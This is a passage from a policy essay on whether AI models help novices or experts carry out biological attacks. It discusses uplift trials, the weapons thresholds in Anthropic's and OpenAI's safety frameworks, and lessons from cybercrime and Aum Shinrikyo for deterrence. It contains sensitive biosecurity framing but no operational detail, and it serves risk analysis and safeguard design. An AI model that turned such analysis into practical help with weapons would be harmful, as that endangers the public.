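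That could overstate how easy the practical work was, since the people who planned well may also have been better in the laboratory. But Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes, so a new trial could find a larger benefit. *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) argues that the simplest forms of biological misuse require only basic laboratory skills. If this is right, inexperience is a weak safeguard even without better AI.

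Both trials recruited novices, who may not gain the most from AI. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that people with some university training in biology may benefit more, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. This resembles the pattern in cybercrime, where AI has mostly helped people with some skill. The most worrying biological cases that Anthropic disclosed in September 2026 also involved trained people. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for research that could have supported weapons development, though that doesn't mean they intended to make weapons.

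### Whom do the safety thresholds have in mind?

AI companies' safety policies specify how much help with weapons a model must be able to give before it needs stronger safeguards. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* set the threshold at the ability to significantly help people "with basic technical backgrounds", such as a science degree, to obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic revised its threshold for novel weapons in May 2026.

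OpenAI's "High" threshold also concerns novices. The blog post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* quotes the definition, which covers meaningful help for "anyone with a basic relevant technical background" to create known biological or chemical threats. Both companies use "novice" to mean someone with some technical education. Most people don't fit that description but millions do, so these thresholds mainly guard against a rise in N.

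The thresholds also reflect different assumptions about what would stop an attacker. Anthropic's earlier threshold covered both obtaining and using a weapon, while OpenAI's requires only help with creating one. A model that helped with production but not dispersal could therefore cross OpenAI's threshold without crossing Anthropic's. Aum had difficulty spreading its material as well as producing it.

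Help for experts is a separate concern. *Risky Business*, by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), describes how OpenAI distinguished "novice uplift" from "expert enhancement" when it classified its ChatGPT Agent as High. Expert enhancement would mostly raise p, or make a successful attack deadlier, without adding many attackers. There is still no agreement on whether novice uplift or expert enhancement matters more. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards before the company releases a High model. A model that reaches the higher "Critical" level also needs safeguards during development.

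A threshold also needs something to compare the model with. OpenAI's definition uses the tools available in 2021, so it counts the combined help from successive models. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) instead compares Beam with an existing model, Kimi K3. Before Beam's release, the company ran a small trial of whether it helped novices with planning more than Kimi K3 did. The trial involved no laboratory work, and its results were not statistically significant. Even a perfect comparison of this kind could miss a gradual rise in risk. If five models in a row each made attackers 20% more likely to succeed than the previous model did, each increase might look small, but together they would make success about 2.5 times as likely.

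### Which lessons from cybercrime carry over?

Cybercriminals could rent tools and expertise long before AI, which may be why AI has added few serious attackers so far. Aum Shinrikyo had no comparable market for biological weapons and had to rely largely on its own members' skills. Sellers have less reason to serve such buyers, because a mass killer is unlikely to become a regular customer and the sale would attract intense police attention. A model that gives good advice could therefore make more difference to biological attacks than to ransomware.

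On the other hand, trial and error is much harder in a laboratory. The 3AM ransomware attacker could try a new command less than two minutes after a failure. Some laboratory tasks in Hong and colleagues' trial took several days, and few people finished the core sequence even with unlimited attempts.

Ransomware groups recover from takedowns because affiliates still want to make money and can work for someone else. Arresting someone who wants to cause mass death leaves no market gap for a rival to fill, so each arrest should prevent more of the harm. But police can't break up a group like Aum by ruining its reputation with customers, as they did with LockBit. Members of the cult's inner circle had taken part in its crimes, which made it hard for them to leave.

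The threat of punishment may not deter someone who is willing to die, but the risk of being traced can still hinder them. Aum avoided legitimate suppliers of biological material, presumably because investigators could have traced an order after an attack, so it had to look for less reliable sources. Controls on suppliers can hinder even people who don't fear prison, if they need to stay free long enough to finish.

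ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) reports an analysis that recommends blocking lone attackers' access to information and materials, but deterring state programmes, which are mostly impossible to block. If AI adds lone attackers, governments will have to rely more on blocking access than they do against states.

Police can choose which ransomware groups to pursue by looking at the damage they have already done. When an attacker's first success could kill many people, police have to look for earlier signs, such as smaller crimes, failed attempts and, with lone attackers, threats made in advance. Aum had killed several people and sprayed Tokyo with biological material well before it attacked the subway, and its failures didn't discourage it. Bleek argues that responding firmly to early offences may prevent worse ones.
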